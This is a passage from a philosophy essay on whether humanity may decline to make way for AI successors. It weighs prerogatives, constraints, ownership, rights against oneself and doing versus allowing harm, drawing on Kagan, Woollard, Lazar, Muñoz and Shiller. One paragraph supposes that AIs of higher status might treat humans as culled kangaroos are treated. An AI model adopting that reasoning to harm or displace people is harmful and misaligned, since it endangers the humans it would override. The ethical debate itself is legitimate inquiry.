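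Philippa Foot tried to remove the puzzle by questioning whether the forbidden act would really have a better outcome. In her view, comparing outcomes belongs to benevolence, which is only one of the virtues and is limited by justice. When justice forbids an act, the claim that it would bring about a better state of affairs has no clear sense in ordinary moral thought. A defender of humanity could then deny that a world reached by Force would be better than one in which humans stayed.

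Scheffler has three objections to Foot's proposal. First, people who aren't consequentialists understand what it means to say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and many moral dilemmas are hard precisely because it would. Second, the puzzle doesn't depend on comparing states of affairs, since you can count the islands. Third, if the consequentialist's question made no sense, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people who reject consequentialism. The second objection seems decisive, though the other two are also good.

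A defender might instead say that morality gives each person the aim of not forcing anyone out, but no aim concerning how many people are forced out overall. Egoism has this structure and doesn't seem paradoxical. Under egoism, you should pursue your own advantage even if fewer people overall would then achieve theirs. But egoists judge acts only by the agent's own interests, and defenders of constraints can't do that, because they hold that a man who would profit from forcing his neighbours out still mustn't do it. Scheffler argues that they can't explain why he should refrain unless forcing people out is bad from some standpoint beyond his own, and from that standpoint fewer such acts would be better.

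Korsgaard (1993) rejects an assumption behind this discussion, that the business of morality is to bring something about. If she is right, we shouldn't think of constraints as obstacles on the way to a goal, and it is less surprising that obeying them doesn't always reduce the number of violations. Scheffler leaves room for such a defence. He allows that maximizing may be only part of rationality, and that constraints might express another part. But he thinks a defence needs more than the fact that constraints feel natural, because the reasoning that makes them look irrational feels natural too. He would also accept a defence within maximizing rationality, if someone could find a further purpose that constraints serve. He hasn't found one, but he says this is hardly conclusive.

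Humanity may not need a constraint as strong as the one in the island case. People who want to force humans out for the successors' sake aim to create good lives, not to prevent other forced removals. A weaker rule could forbid forcing people out to benefit others, but allow it when that is the only way to prevent more forced removals. This rule would forbid Force and let you save the five islands. But it would still sometimes forbid the best outcome, so its defenders would have to explain why preventing five removals can justify a sixth when creating billions of excellent lives cannot. They could appeal to a moral difference between preventing losses and creating beings who will enjoy benefits, but they would need to defend it.

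### When could a cost excuse harm?

Even if morality contains constraints, as most people believe, we still have to ask how they interact with the prerogative. If losing their future can excuse humans from making room for the AIs, why couldn't it also excuse them for killing the AIs? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views, which differ over whether what an agent stands to lose can weigh against *negative duties*, such as the duties not to kill or lie.

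The simplest view is that the agent's costs weigh against every duty. Negative duties are stronger, so it takes more to outweigh them. For example, losing your legs might excuse you from saving a life without permitting you to take one. In the Encyclopedia's illustration, you may kill an innocent person only to save at least 100 others, and your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten. Saving your own life could then never justify the killing by itself, but it could make a difference in a close case, because 90 lives might be enough if one of them was yours.

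Suppose that in Harm, killing must prevent a loss 100 times as great as the one it inflicts. The existing AIs would lose 600 units, leaving aside AI lives that haven't begun, so killing them would have to prevent a loss of 60,000. Humans would lose 100 units by giving way, which an M of 10 raises to 1,000, so Harm is forbidden by a wide margin. But if humans would lose 6,000 units by giving way, they may kill the AIs to avoid that loss, while a neutral third party may kill the AIs on their behalf only if humans stand to lose 60,000. Eight billion people could easily lose that much between them, at least if we may add their losses together, and the first population of conscious AIs might be very small.

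A threshold like this also weakens humanity's protection against Force. Compulsion would do humans 300 units of harm in total, so others would have to gain 30,000 units to justify it. The gain in the worked example is only 600, but a large enough population of successors would gain 30,000. To rule out Force whatever the numbers, defenders of humanity need either a constraint without a threshold or one that ignores the benefits of creating new lives.

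Other philosophers, among whom the Encyclopedia cites Nancy Davis, Jonathan Quong and Kamm, think that what the agent stands to lose weighs against some negative duties but not others. Davis and Quong use this idea to explain why you may vaporise the innocent man who is about to fall on you. He still has a right not to be killed, but your permission to protect your own life outweighs it. Some philosophers reason the same way about a runaway trolley that is heading for you. They think you may divert it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, or destroy it with a bomb that will also kill him, although a third party may not divert it for you. Yet many of them, including Quong and Kamm, deny that you may save yourself by throwing an innocent person in front of the trolley, because you would then be using his death as a means.

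On this view, humans may not choose Harm, however much they would lose by giving way, because they would be killing the AIs as a means. Killing AIs as a side effect might be different. Suppose a flood is about to destroy several human cities, and humans can save them by opening a gate that sends the water towards the AIs' buildings. Someone who thinks you may divert the trolley might also think humans may open the gate. But this permission wouldn't help humans avoid a slow and voluntary decline, which threatens nobody's life.

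Quong is aware that a permission to harm innocent people needs firm limits. In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, he said that morality has to leave people some room to give their own lives more than their impersonal weight, but that an answer which stopped there would be "far too permissive". His argument in *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous case, in which music lovers have connected an unconscious violinist to your body without your consent, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Nearly everyone thinks you may unplug yourself, even though this kills an innocent person. Quong believes that a limited prerogative partly explains why you may, but his argument relies only on the verdict. He then claims that unplugging yourself is relevantly like intentionally killing an innocent person in self-defence.

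Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist case supports a prerogative to override rights only if the violinist has a right to stay connected. He thinks the violinist clearly has no such right, and notes that no Western legal system would make you compensate the violinist's dependants. He adds that Quong had earlier worried that saving one life, even your own, might not be important enough to justify infringing someone else's right not to be killed.

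This is a serious objection to using the violinist as evidence for a prerogative to harm, although Quong's paper also offers an independent argument. Either way, the case gives little support to Harm, because the AIs that humans would kill have their own power supply and aren't attached to anyone's body. If they are conscious and have the same moral standing as people, they presumably have the same right not to be killed.

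The view that only some negative duties give way to what the agent would lose by keeping them also has trouble explaining its exceptions. As the Encyclopedia notes, when you vaporise the falling man, you intend his death as a means of saving yourself. If throwing someone in front of a trolley is wrong because it kills him as a means, defenders of the view need to say more about why firing the ray gun is permissible.

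The remaining possibility is that the agent's own losses never weigh against a negative duty. Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe have defended positions of this kind. On such a view, a killing might be justified if it did enough good overall, but never because it benefited the killer. Humans could then cite the loss of their future as a reason to refuse to give way but not as a reason to kill, which is just what defenders of humanity want.

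Such a constraint, however, fits most comfortably in a theory like W. D. Ross's, which gives humans no permission to refuse. As Kagan points out, a theory can contain constraints without a general permission to do less than the best. On Ross's view, humans could not kill the AIs, but they would have to give way if that was best and violated no other duty. If we add a prerogative to refuse, we have to explain why the loss to humans that supports it counts against the duty to give way but not against the duty not to kill.

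The obvious explanation, that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, is incomplete. A stronger duty only takes a larger cost to outweigh. That would explain why humans need a much better excuse for killing the AIs than for declining to make room for them, but not why the loss of humanity's future could never be a good enough excuse.

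## Can one principle support both the permission and a ban on harm?

So far, defenders of humanity have needed separate answers to Kagan's two questions. They have used a prerogative to justify refusing to give way, and added a constraint to forbid killing for gain.

A single principle could support both the permission and the ban on harm if it gave people a say over certain things, instead of giving extra weight to their losses. If you may refuse to give a stranger your kidney because it is yours, the same idea explains why you may not take the stranger's, however badly you need one. Muñoz, in *From Rights to Prerogatives*, imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone's body stops it. Nobody may throw you in front of it, and you don't have to throw yourself. He thinks it would be bizarre if these two facts were unrelated.

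In humanity's case, the principle would have to permit Refuse and forbid Harm without a separate rule. It would also have to pass Kagan's three-part test, so it must sometimes require sacrifices and always leave people free to make them. Philosophers have looked for such a principle in ownership, the status of persons, cooperation and rights.

### Owning your body

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) starts from what it means for a thing to belong to someone. If other people may drive your car or take it apart whenever they need to, it isn't really your car. It belongs to you only if your needs and wishes count for more than theirs in deciding what happens to it. Woollard applies this to bodies, developing an idea of Warren Quinn's.

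Woollard expanded the argument in her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks others can impose on you in two ways. They impose causally when they damage your body for their own ends, and normatively when their needs give you a duty to use your body for them. A strong ban on doing harm protects you from the first. To protect you from the second, the ban on allowing harm has to be weaker, so that you needn't help every time someone else needs your body more than you do. Woollard therefore derives both a constraint and a permission from the claim that your body is yours.

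Your authority over your body has limits, and Woollard thinks they depend partly on how personally involved you are. You rarely come across a drowning child, so a duty to make a large sacrifice when you do still leaves you in charge of your life, but appeals from distant charities never stop, and a duty to make the same sacrifice each time would leave you very little. In Marshall's interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard said she was inclined to think that you needn't break your own legs even to save the drowning child.

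If the AIs next door were about to lose their power supply, humans would be personally involved in an emergency and might have to give up a lot to help. A duty to make room for beings who don't yet exist would not involve a rescue and would govern every family for most of a thousand years, so it looks like the kind of demand that Woollard's principle excludes. The principle also forbids Harm, because the AIs' bodies, or whatever they have instead of bodies, belong to them.

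Kagan could deny that your body is yours in this sense. Consequentialists think that everyone's needs count equally in settling what happens to it, so they will suspect that Woollard is just restating the disputed permission and constraint. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she has three replies. The first is that the claim may need no further support. The second is that accepting it has good consequences, because people can commit to long projects only if they can count on the use of their bodies. The third, her main reply, is that denying the claim is disrespectful. People's sense of who they are is bound up with their bodies, and someone who always had to serve the greater good could not choose her own ends or pursue them over time.

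The appeal to good consequences won't help humanity, because it has to count the successors' projects too. Her main reply is better, but it faces the same objection as the appeal to moral autonomy: people with a duty to serve the greater good could still choose other ends. The reviewer finds the core argument convincing because it shows that its opponents have to give up people's authority over their own bodies. That is a lot to give up, though Kagan has never claimed that his view fits common sense.

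### Persons as ends in themselves

Lazar recounts in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* that Frances Kamm defended constraints by arguing from the Kantian idea that persons are ends in themselves, so nobody may use them for the greater good. Kagan answered that his own view also gives people a privileged status, because it can require others to make sacrifices to meet each person's needs, and he asked which privilege was better.

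Lazar replies that one principle can support both the permission and the ban. Your well-being matters, but you also matter *unconditionally*, so your weight in a decision never depends only on how much well-being you stand to gain or lose. If you had to accept a loss of 10 units whenever someone else would gain 11, you would be a "mere site for the realisation of value", counting only for what you add to the total. Since you are more than that, you may refuse the trade, and no one may impose it on another person. But other people's well-being matters too, so you must still accept a small loss to give someone else a much larger benefit.

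Lazar's account also permits generosity that makes the outcome worse. Two people are crossing a desert, and the larger one, who is more dehydrated, gives the last of the water to the smaller. He does nothing wrong, although the water would have done him more good. Similarly, a generation of humans might be free to give way even if the successors would gain slightly less than the humans lost. Scheffler's prerogative does not permit this, because it only lets people favour themselves.

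The account seems well suited to this dispute, because anyone who tells humans to make way for beings that would contain more well-being appears to regard humans as containers for it. But a slow decline removes no living person. Those alive would have to accept some losses, and Lazar's principle protects them only when the gain to others is not too much larger than their loss. If humans would lose 100 units and others would gain 5,000, the difference is hardly marginal. Lazar acknowledges that his argument shows that people have some permissions, but not how extensive they are.

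Lazar also gives a reason to doubt Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, on which the goodness of new lives can justify creating them but never require it. Lazar finds it implausible that a large enough consideration could justify almost anything, yet never require anything. If saving enough people can justify killing one person, he thinks, it can also require a sacrifice from you. He is discussing people who already exist, but the argument might extend to new lives. If trillions of excellent lives could justify forcing humanity out, it would be odd if they couldn't give humanity even a slight duty to make room. Mogensen's defenders could avoid this by denying that new lives ever justify serious harm, which would also protect humanity from Force.

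The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises Kagan's worry that arguments like these only restate the permission in grander terms. Lazar answers that mattering unconditionally explains much else, including constraints and why it is wrong to treat one person's gain as cancelling another's loss. This answers the worry, but it won't persuade someone who rejects constraints as well as the permission.

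It might persuade someone who accepts constraints and rejects permissions, as Ross does. Lazar argues that this combination is unstable. If morality could require you to bear a loss for someone else's slightly larger gain, other people could usually make you bear it, for example by taxing you. He allows exceptions, such as a father's duty to love his children, which nobody could usefully enforce. A duty to have fewer children may be another exception, because enforcing it could involve intruding on people's bodies. If so, someone can consistently accept Lazar's argument about taxes, reject Force, and still think it wrong for humans to refuse.

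### Terms of cooperation

R. H. Myers's *Prerogatives and Restrictions from the Cooperative Point of View* (1994) appeals to moral cooperation instead. A simple argument of this kind treats promoting the good as a joint undertaking, which needs terms that each participant can reasonably accept. Nobody would accept terms that required her to give up everything whenever others would gain slightly more, or that let others injure her for their own advantage. AIs who live alongside humans can make and keep agreements, so the terms would protect them from Harm. Beings who don't exist can't take part, so humans would break no agreement by declining to create them.

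This simple argument leaves open what makes terms reasonable. If the participants care only about their own advantage, the strongest can hold out for more, which should worry humans who expect to bargain with more capable AIs. If they are impartial, they may choose whatever terms have the best results, and the successors' enormous gains must be counted again. To avoid both problems, we need to know in advance what a participant may refuse to give up, which is the very permission we wanted cooperation to explain.

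### Kagan's self-constraint argument

Kagan constructed a more ingenious argument in *The limits of morality*, and then rejected it. Muñoz explains it with an example. Amanda can save a stranger, Bert, only by crushing someone's arm. If the arm is Clayton's, she may not crush it without Clayton's consent, even to save a life. If the arm is her own, and people have the same rights against themselves as against others, she may not crush it without her own consent.

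The argument first explains why Amanda may make the sacrifice. If she is willing, the only person whose arm is at stake has consented. It then explains why she needn't make it. If she is unwilling, she would be crushing an arm without its owner's consent, which is wrong and so can't be her duty. The argument therefore seems to derive the permission from the constraint on harm, and nobody could then use the permission as an excuse for breaking the constraint.

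Muñoz accepts the first half but finds a serious flaw in the second. It frees Amanda from having to make the sacrifice by making the sacrifice wrong. But if she keeps her arm, we think that saving Bert would have been heroic, not wrong. A prerogative leaves an act optional whatever the agent decides, so a ban that applies only to the unwilling isn't a prerogative. Applied to humanity, the argument would imply that every generation that preferred to stay had a duty to stay. Its members couldn't say that giving way would have been admirable but optional.

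Kagan rejected the argument for a different reason. If you decide to make a sacrifice, you cooperate in it, so you can't be its unwilling victim. A constraint that disappears when the victim cooperates therefore never makes your own sacrifice wrong. Kagan concluded that such a constraint can't give you permission to refuse the sacrifice.

### Muñoz's repair

Muñoz agrees that you can't intentionally violate a right against yourself if you can waive it, and he uses this to repair the argument. He compares such a right to a bomb behind a door that leads to treasure. Normally the bomb is a reason to stay out, but if you know that it switches itself off whenever you come near, you can ignore it when deciding whether to go in. Philosophers call a feature *finkish* if it vanishes in just the circumstances where it would normally take effect. Amanda's right over her arm is finkish because she waives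 it by deciding to crush the arm. It therefore gives her no reason against saving Bert, and saving him is never wrong.

The right matters when other people demand that Amanda justify herself. If she keeps her arm, she hasn't waived the right, and she can answer that the arm is hers and she is unwilling to lose it. Muñoz points out that you can refuse to give up your own kidney by saying "it's mine", much as you can refuse to steal a stranger's by saying "it's theirs". Neither answer implies that one person's welfare matters more than another's. A right against yourself can thus permit you to keep your kidney without giving you any reason to keep it. Other reasons can outweigh this right, and Muñoz thinks you would have to donate if your kidney could save a thousand lives.

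If this works, it explains why the loss of humanity's future could excuse refusal but not killing. The excuse depends on what humans have rights over, not on how much they would lose. You can refuse to give someone your kidney because it's yours, but you can't keep someone else's kidney on that ground. Similarly, humans can appeal to rights over themselves when others demand that they give way, but those rights don't justify killing AIs who have rights of their own and haven't waived them. The principle also counts against Force, since the people who would carry it out don't have humanity's consent.

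If the symmetry between yourself and others is strict, it also seems to determine how much humanity may refuse. Your right then has the same weight against you as against other people, so you must make a sacrifice only when the benefit is large enough for someone else to impose it on you. Suppose the benefit must be 100 times the loss. Humans who would lose 100 units could then refuse any gain up to 10,000, whereas an M of 10 would let them refuse gains only up to 1,000. Beyond 10,000, they would have to give way, and others could make them do so. But the point at which you must make a sacrifice probably differs from the point at which others may impose it. Many people would say that you must accept a broken finger to save a child's life, but would hesitate to say that you may break a bystander's finger to do so.

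### Why not use ordinary rights?

Rights against yourself are a strange idea, so Muñoz first checks whether more familiar rights could explain the permission. "You have a right to keep your kidney" may only mean that you may keep it, which doesn't explain why you may. A right against interference doesn't explain this either, just as the rich man's right against burglars doesn't show that he may keep all his money. So if a right to reproductive autonomy means only that nobody may interfere, it can't show that humans do nothing wrong by having children.

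Defenders of humanity can't justify Refuse just by pointing out that it violates nobody's rights. G. E. M. Anscombe seems to have thought that you may do less than the best as long as you meet that condition. If so, humanity may refuse, because beings who never exist have no rights to violate. But Muñoz describes a man who dumps sludge on the moon. He wrongs nobody, because nobody owns the moon, yet it is wrong to ruin something so lovely. Muñoz adds that the non-identity problem may provide similar cases.

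Paul Hurley came closest to Muñoz's view in a 1995 paper. He argued that morality protects everyone from being sacrificed for the greater good, and that when the person at risk is the agent, this protection is a range of permissible options. Muñoz credits him with pioneering the idea that people have the same protection from themselves as from others, but takes him to mean that they can't waive it. If Amanda can't waive it, a reason that forbids her to crush Clayton's arm should also forbid her to crush her own. Hurley might mean that Amanda has a reason to permit herself some options, but she doesn't decide what morality permits, so it isn't clear what she would have reason to do.

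### Can anyone have a right against herself?

Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that duties to oneself are impossible. He reasoned that if you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you and can release you, but nobody can release herself from a duty. In *What We Owe to Ourselves* (2019), Muñoz argues that people can release themselves, as when a student who has to turn up for an exam drops the class. Others object that poking someone else's eye is wrong but poking your own isn't. Muñoz replies that consent explains the difference, because you consent to whatever you decide to do.

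The bomb example poses a bigger problem. If someone tells you to fetch the treasure, you can't excuse yourself by citing a bomb that you know will switch off. Why, then, can you cite in your defence a right that would vanish if you acted against it? Muñoz answers that a bomb matters only because it might explode, while a right matters in itself, as a promise does. The distinction is reasonable, but he admits that consequentialists can't use it. His repair is therefore more useful to people who already believe in rights and want to know whether permissions come with them than to anyone who shares Kagan's doubts about both.

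Muñoz has most difficulty with the objection that even if you have a right to keep your kidney, you should waive that right because you would do more good. He accepts that you must sometimes waive a right. In one of his examples, he has promised Frieda that he will give blood if she needs it during surgery. The nurse may not draw his blood without his consent, but it would be wrong for him to refuse. To explain why the greater good doesn't oblige you to waive a right as the promise does, he proposes that you also have a right not to lose that right, a further right not to lose the second, and so on without end.

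Muñoz offers some evidence for these extra rights. If the state seized your bicycle but let you go on riding it whenever you liked, it would still owe you an explanation, and perhaps compensation, for taking away your rights over it. But this shows only that *other people* may not strip you of your rights. To derive a right against yourself, we have to assume the symmetry again. Muñoz concedes that the extra rights are far from obvious. Kagan could fairly say that this raises his original question again. He asked why you needn't give up what is yours for the greater good, and Muñoz answers that you have another right not to.

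### Would the AIs have the same rights?

Lazar (2020) argues in *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* that you own your interests, and so have a say in whether they count for or against an act. He thinks full moral status most likely depends on being a rational agent, and he leaves animals aside because they lack the rational capacities to sacrifice their interests or withdraw them from consideration. The AIs in this case have those capacities. They can make plans and give or refuse consent, so they should have the same permissions and the same protection from harm as humans.

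Doubts about whether the AIs feel anything might not remove that protection. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be beings whose autonomy merits respect even though nothing is good or bad for them. A kidney seems to be yours because you are someone who can mind what happens to it, not because you are human. This counts against reserving the principle for humans by basing it on species membership, as defenders of humanity might try to do.

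It would be more worrying for humans if the successors had a higher status. Lazar thinks that status comes in degrees, and that it can be right to cull some kangaroos so that the rest of the population flourishes, because kangaroos lack the status of persons. AIs who reasoned far better than humans might wonder whether they could treat humans the same way. The natural reply is that status stops rising once a being can reason about how to live, which is why a brilliant person has no stronger right to life than a dull one. This reply seems right, but it needs an argument, since humans would be setting the threshold just below their own level.

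Basing everything on consent creates another problem. Designers with the fine control over minds that Shiller expects could build AIs that gladly agreed to die when humans wanted their land. These AIs would have waived their rights, so killing them might wrong nobody, and Harm would then be permissible. However, Muñoz thinks that some treatment, such as grotesque debasement or egregious harm, wrongs even a person who consents to it. A defender of the rights view could also refuse to count consent that the other party had designed into the victim.

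### What can humans call their own?

Your right to your own body is a convincing defence for keeping a kidney, and nearly as good a defence for staying alive or deciding whether to become pregnant. But a child is not part of its parents' bodies once it is born, and the food and electricity it will use over eighty years never were. Rights over your body may therefore explain why you needn't remain childless for the successors' sake, but not why your grandchildren should have the land rather than the successors.

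People do own land and power stations. Lazar thinks you may waste some of your own money, and Woollard extends her argument to resources other than bodies, though her justification concentrates on bodies. But your claim to a field depends on law and history in a way that your claim to your kidney doesn't. Many titles go back to conquest, and humans wrote the rules of property without expecting anyone else to need a share. A farmer can reasonably tell his neighbour that a field is his, but it is less clear that all landowners can together say the same to a new population that arrived after they had divided everything.

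Nobody can say "it's mine" about a resource that nobody owns, such as the asteroids or the sunlight that streams past the Earth into space. If the successors could live on these resources and humans kept them out, humans would be in much the same position as the man who dumps sludge on the moon. They might violate nobody's property rights, but they would need some other defence, such as what they would lose by sharing, or Mogensen's view that nobody ever has to create good lives.

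Defenders of humanity can extend their claim from their bodies to some resources, because authority over your own body would be worth very little if others could take all the food and land. This supports a claim to enough land and energy for the humans who exist, and perhaps for the children they choose to have, but not to everything humans now hold. So on the rights view, humanity might be permitted to stay on a small part of the Earth for as long as it likes, but be required to let the successors use much of the rest.

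A treaty that bound the present generation could put even that small part in doubt, because humans, like Frieda's donor, might do wrong by insisting on their rights. Once the AIs owned the land, they could say "it's mine", and humans who stayed would be using someone else's property. In Woollard's account, who owns a resource can determine whether withdrawing it harms people or merely fails to help them.

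## Is refusing to give way a failure to help or a way of harming?

A constraint on harming, Scheffler's no-harm prerogative and Woollard's principle of ownership all forbid humans to kill AIs for their land. They allow Refuse only because refusing seems to harm nobody. If keeping the land were a way of harming the successors, all three would count against Refuse as well as Harm. These defences of Refuse therefore work only if the difference between harming and failing to help is morally important, and if refusing counts as failing to help. Shiller doubts that such a difference can be found in cases involving future generations.

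### From not damaging the future to improving it

Shiller supports his Future Beneficence Principle by pairing it with one that few people would reject. Under the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, people should not improve their own lives if future generations would lose far more as a result, even if the choice affects who will exist. A country that keeps heating the climate to grow slightly richer violates this principle. Shiller asks why it would be wrong to leave the future worse but acceptable to decline to make it better.

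One could answer that polluters do something to the future, while people who decline to make a sacrifice only allow it to be worse than it could have been. Shiller replies that this distinction seems plausible because of the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. Murderers usually want their victims dead, while people who ignore a famine appeal don't want anyone to starve. But his two principles assume nothing about intentions, so a difference in intention can't distinguish them.

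Another possible answer is that you mustn't lower anyone's well-being but needn't raise it. But the people born into the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, so the policy has lowered nobody's well-being (the non-identity problem). Shiller infers that a rule against lowering well-being must really be a rule against choosing a lower overall level of it. Suppose the polluting country brings about a population whose members each have 40 units of well-being, when it could have brought about an equally large population at 60. Humans who refuse to give way bring about a population at 60 when they could have brought about one at 120. If polluting is wrong because it means choosing the lower level, refusing to give way looks wrong too.

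### Can you harm someone without making her life worse?

Shiller's point about intentions is the weakest part of his argument. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, describes a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. He may drive past a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder if the delay would be fatal to the other two, but he may not push a boulder onto the trapped man to clear the road. He doesn't intend the man's death in either case, so the difference between intending and foreseeing can't explain why only one seems wrong.

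The polluting country resembles the rescuer who pushes the boulder. It burns coal, the sea rises, a house floods, and a woman drowns. When humans decline to create successors, nothing comparable happens to anyone. Shiller would answer that the woman can't complain, since she wouldn't have existed without the policy. But you can harm someone and still leave her better off overall. In one of Kagan's examples, which Woollard discusses, a king saves his wife from choking and stabs her in the leg at the same time. He has injured her, even though she is better off than if he had never existed.

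The comparison is imperfect because the king could presumably have saved his wife without stabbing her, while no policy could have given the drowned woman her life without the flood. We don't blame a surgeon for a cut that saves the patient, but a surgeon cuts for the patient's sake and normally with her consent, whereas the country burned its coal for money. It seems reasonable to say that the flood harms the woman and that refusing to create successors harms nobody.

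This reply doesn't work for every way of damaging the future. Suppose a country uses up its topsoil and metals, so that later generations have poor lives that are still worth living. The country has only brought worse-off people into existence instead of better-off ones, as humans would if they refused to give way. Most people would still condemn it, which makes Shiller's argument hard to answer here. A defender of humanity could say that each generation owes a decent inheritance to whoever comes next. Humans who refused would meet that duty, because their descendants would inherit a decent world. Shiller could reasonably ask why the duty requires only a decent inheritance when something much better would require so little sacrifice.

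### Is there a neutral course of history?

In a footnote, Shiller considers judging an act by how it changes the direction of history. On this view, we would have a duty not to divert the future towards less well-being, but no duty to divert it towards more. He thinks this may make sense when we can tell where history is heading independently of our own actions. But in the case of replacement, the future depends so heavily on our choices that he sees no obvious way to determine where it is heading.

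He seems to be right that the course history is on is a poor basis for the permission. If nobody has planned any successors, humanity's survival looks like the natural course and giving way a diversion from it. But if the old treaty is about to take effect, the AIs will get the land unless humans act. And if human birth rates are already falling while the AIs multiply, humanity is on course to disappear, and survival would be the diversion. It would be strange if these facts alone decided whether humans may refuse, when everyone stands to gain or lose the same amount in each case.

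People's judgements also depend on how an outcome is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said that one treatment would certainly save 200, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble that would save the same number on average. When they said that 400 would die under that treatment, only 22% chose it. "Humans keep their land" and "the AIs go without land" may similarly describe the same outcome and get different reactions.

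Frances Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing still holds despite this problem. In one case, you are driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of deadly snakes arrives, and one healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose a life they now have, so you can't describe anyone's death as a missed gain, but you still may not run over the one to save the five. This is a good answer for the road case, but less ordinary cases are harder.

 

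Colombo, whom the Encyclopedia also cites, suggests that the distinction is a reliable guide in standard cases but less reliable in unusual or underdescribed ones. Replacing a species is both unusual and underdescribed.

### Do benefits to the future have to count?

Shiller also argues that we should accept both principles or neither, because most large policies have both good and bad effects in the far future. If we had special reasons not to harm future people and no reasons to benefit them, we might have to reject almost every policy, including those that did far more good than harm.

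MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) develop a similar problem in *The paralysis argument*. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore who is born. Those people will change who is born after them. Some of these people will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, while other fatal accidents will be prevented. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone, for a prize of one dollar. If reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons to do good, you shouldn't roll the dice, and by the same reasoning you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

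They think the most promising escape is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. This is awkward for defenders of humanity, who typically want a strong ban on harm and only a modest duty to help.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers another reply, which appeals to the risks that people face as judged in advance. On a natural version of this reply, the special reason against doing harm applies only when an act raises someone's risk of being harmed. As far as anyone can tell, your drive raises nobody's risk of dying in 2150, but cutting off the AIs' power plainly raises their risk of harm, so the ban on Harm would survive.

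Shiller also needs to show that benefits to future people can create duties, but his argument shows only that they must be able to outweigh some harms. On the Non-Requiring View that Mogensen defends, the good lives an act would create can justify the act without requiring it. A government could then adopt a policy that did more good than harm, and humanity could still decline to create successors.

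### Three ways of refusing

So far, refusing has mostly meant not creating anyone. But humans could also refuse to share energy with AIs that already exist, or take back energy that those AIs are using. Philosophers who accept the distinction between doing and allowing would not treat all three cases alike.

Not creating successors is the easiest form of refusal to defend. Warren Quinn held that you do harm when your most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow it when that contribution is a failure to act. Declining to build successors is a failure to act, so on Quinn's account it could at most allow harm. Philippa Foot held that you do harm when you start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it. Here there is no such sequence, so humans do no harm on her account either. Nor is there any harm to allow, unless lives that never begin count as losses. This defence covers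 only successors that humans would have to make themselves. If existing AIs were building new ones and humans wrecked their factories, humans would be acting to prevent those lives.

Now suppose the existing AIs' power supply is failing, and humans keep energy that could save them. Foot and Quinn would both call this allowing harm. Some other tests give less stable answers, because they depend on what would have happened without the agent. Kagan considered and rejected one such test, on which you do harm if the victim would have been better off had you never existed. The answer here depends on which humans we imagine never existed. Without the present generation, the AIs might have inherited every power station on Earth, so humans would be harming them by keeping the energy. But without any humans at all, nobody would have built the AIs, so humans would only be allowing the harm.

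Alan Donagan's test is to consider what would have happened if the agent had not acted at the time. If every human fell asleep, the AIs could take the energy only if someone had left the doors unlocked. Whether refusal harms the AIs or merely fails to help them would then depend on whether the doors were locked, which is hard to believe.

Woollard thinks these tests wrongly assume that someone who does harm must make a difference to whether it happens. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to fire if he hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin clearly kills him. Similarly, a country that destroyed the AIs couldn't excuse itself by saying its neighbour would have done so. Woollard suggests applying the tests to the agent's behaviour instead of the harm. If humans didn't exist, it would still be true that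 no human handed over any energy, so keeping the energy counts as inaction.

Taking energy back causes the most disagreement. Suppose humans have supplied the AIs with energy for years and now throw a switch to cut it off. This is doing harm on Quinn's account, because throwing a switch is an action. It is allowing harm on the usual reading of Foot, because the humans only remove a barrier to the harm.

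Jeff McMahan thinks the answer depends on the case. If a firefighter puts out a net for a man jumping from a burning building and the man's enemy takes it away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he merely allows the man to die. McMahan proposes that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided it yourself and it either needs further help from you or isn't yet working. On this view, humans would not be *doing* harm if they switched off a power station that they had to keep refuelling, but they would be if they switched off a solar farm that they had given the AIs and that ran by itself. Woollard puts more weight on who owns the protection, so you may move your own net to save your wife, but not one that belongs to the person who is falling.

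Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such cases in a separate category between doing and allowing harm. They think you must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Suppose, for illustration, that humans may give their own losses a weight of 10 when they decline to supply energy and 5 when they cut it off. If humans would lose 100 units and the AIs would lose 600, humans may decline to start supplying the AIs but may not disconnect them.

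| Account | Not creating successors | Keeping energy that AIs need | Cutting off energy that AIs use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, as usually read | Not doing harm | Allowing | Allowing |
| Quinn | Not doing harm | Allowing | Doing |
| McMahan | Not doing harm | Allowing | Allowing if humans provide it and must keep doing so; otherwise doing |
| Woollard | Not doing harm | Allowing if the energy is humans' own | Allowing if the supply is humans' own; doing if it is the AIs' |
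| Barry and Øverland | Not doing harm | Allowing | In between |

Cutting off the supply may be seriously wrong even when it counts as allowing harm. If you moved your net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call you a murderer. Woollard concludes that the difference between action and inaction matters morally too. Humans who disconnected the AIs to save a little money would be in a similar position to someone who moved the net to protect its frame.

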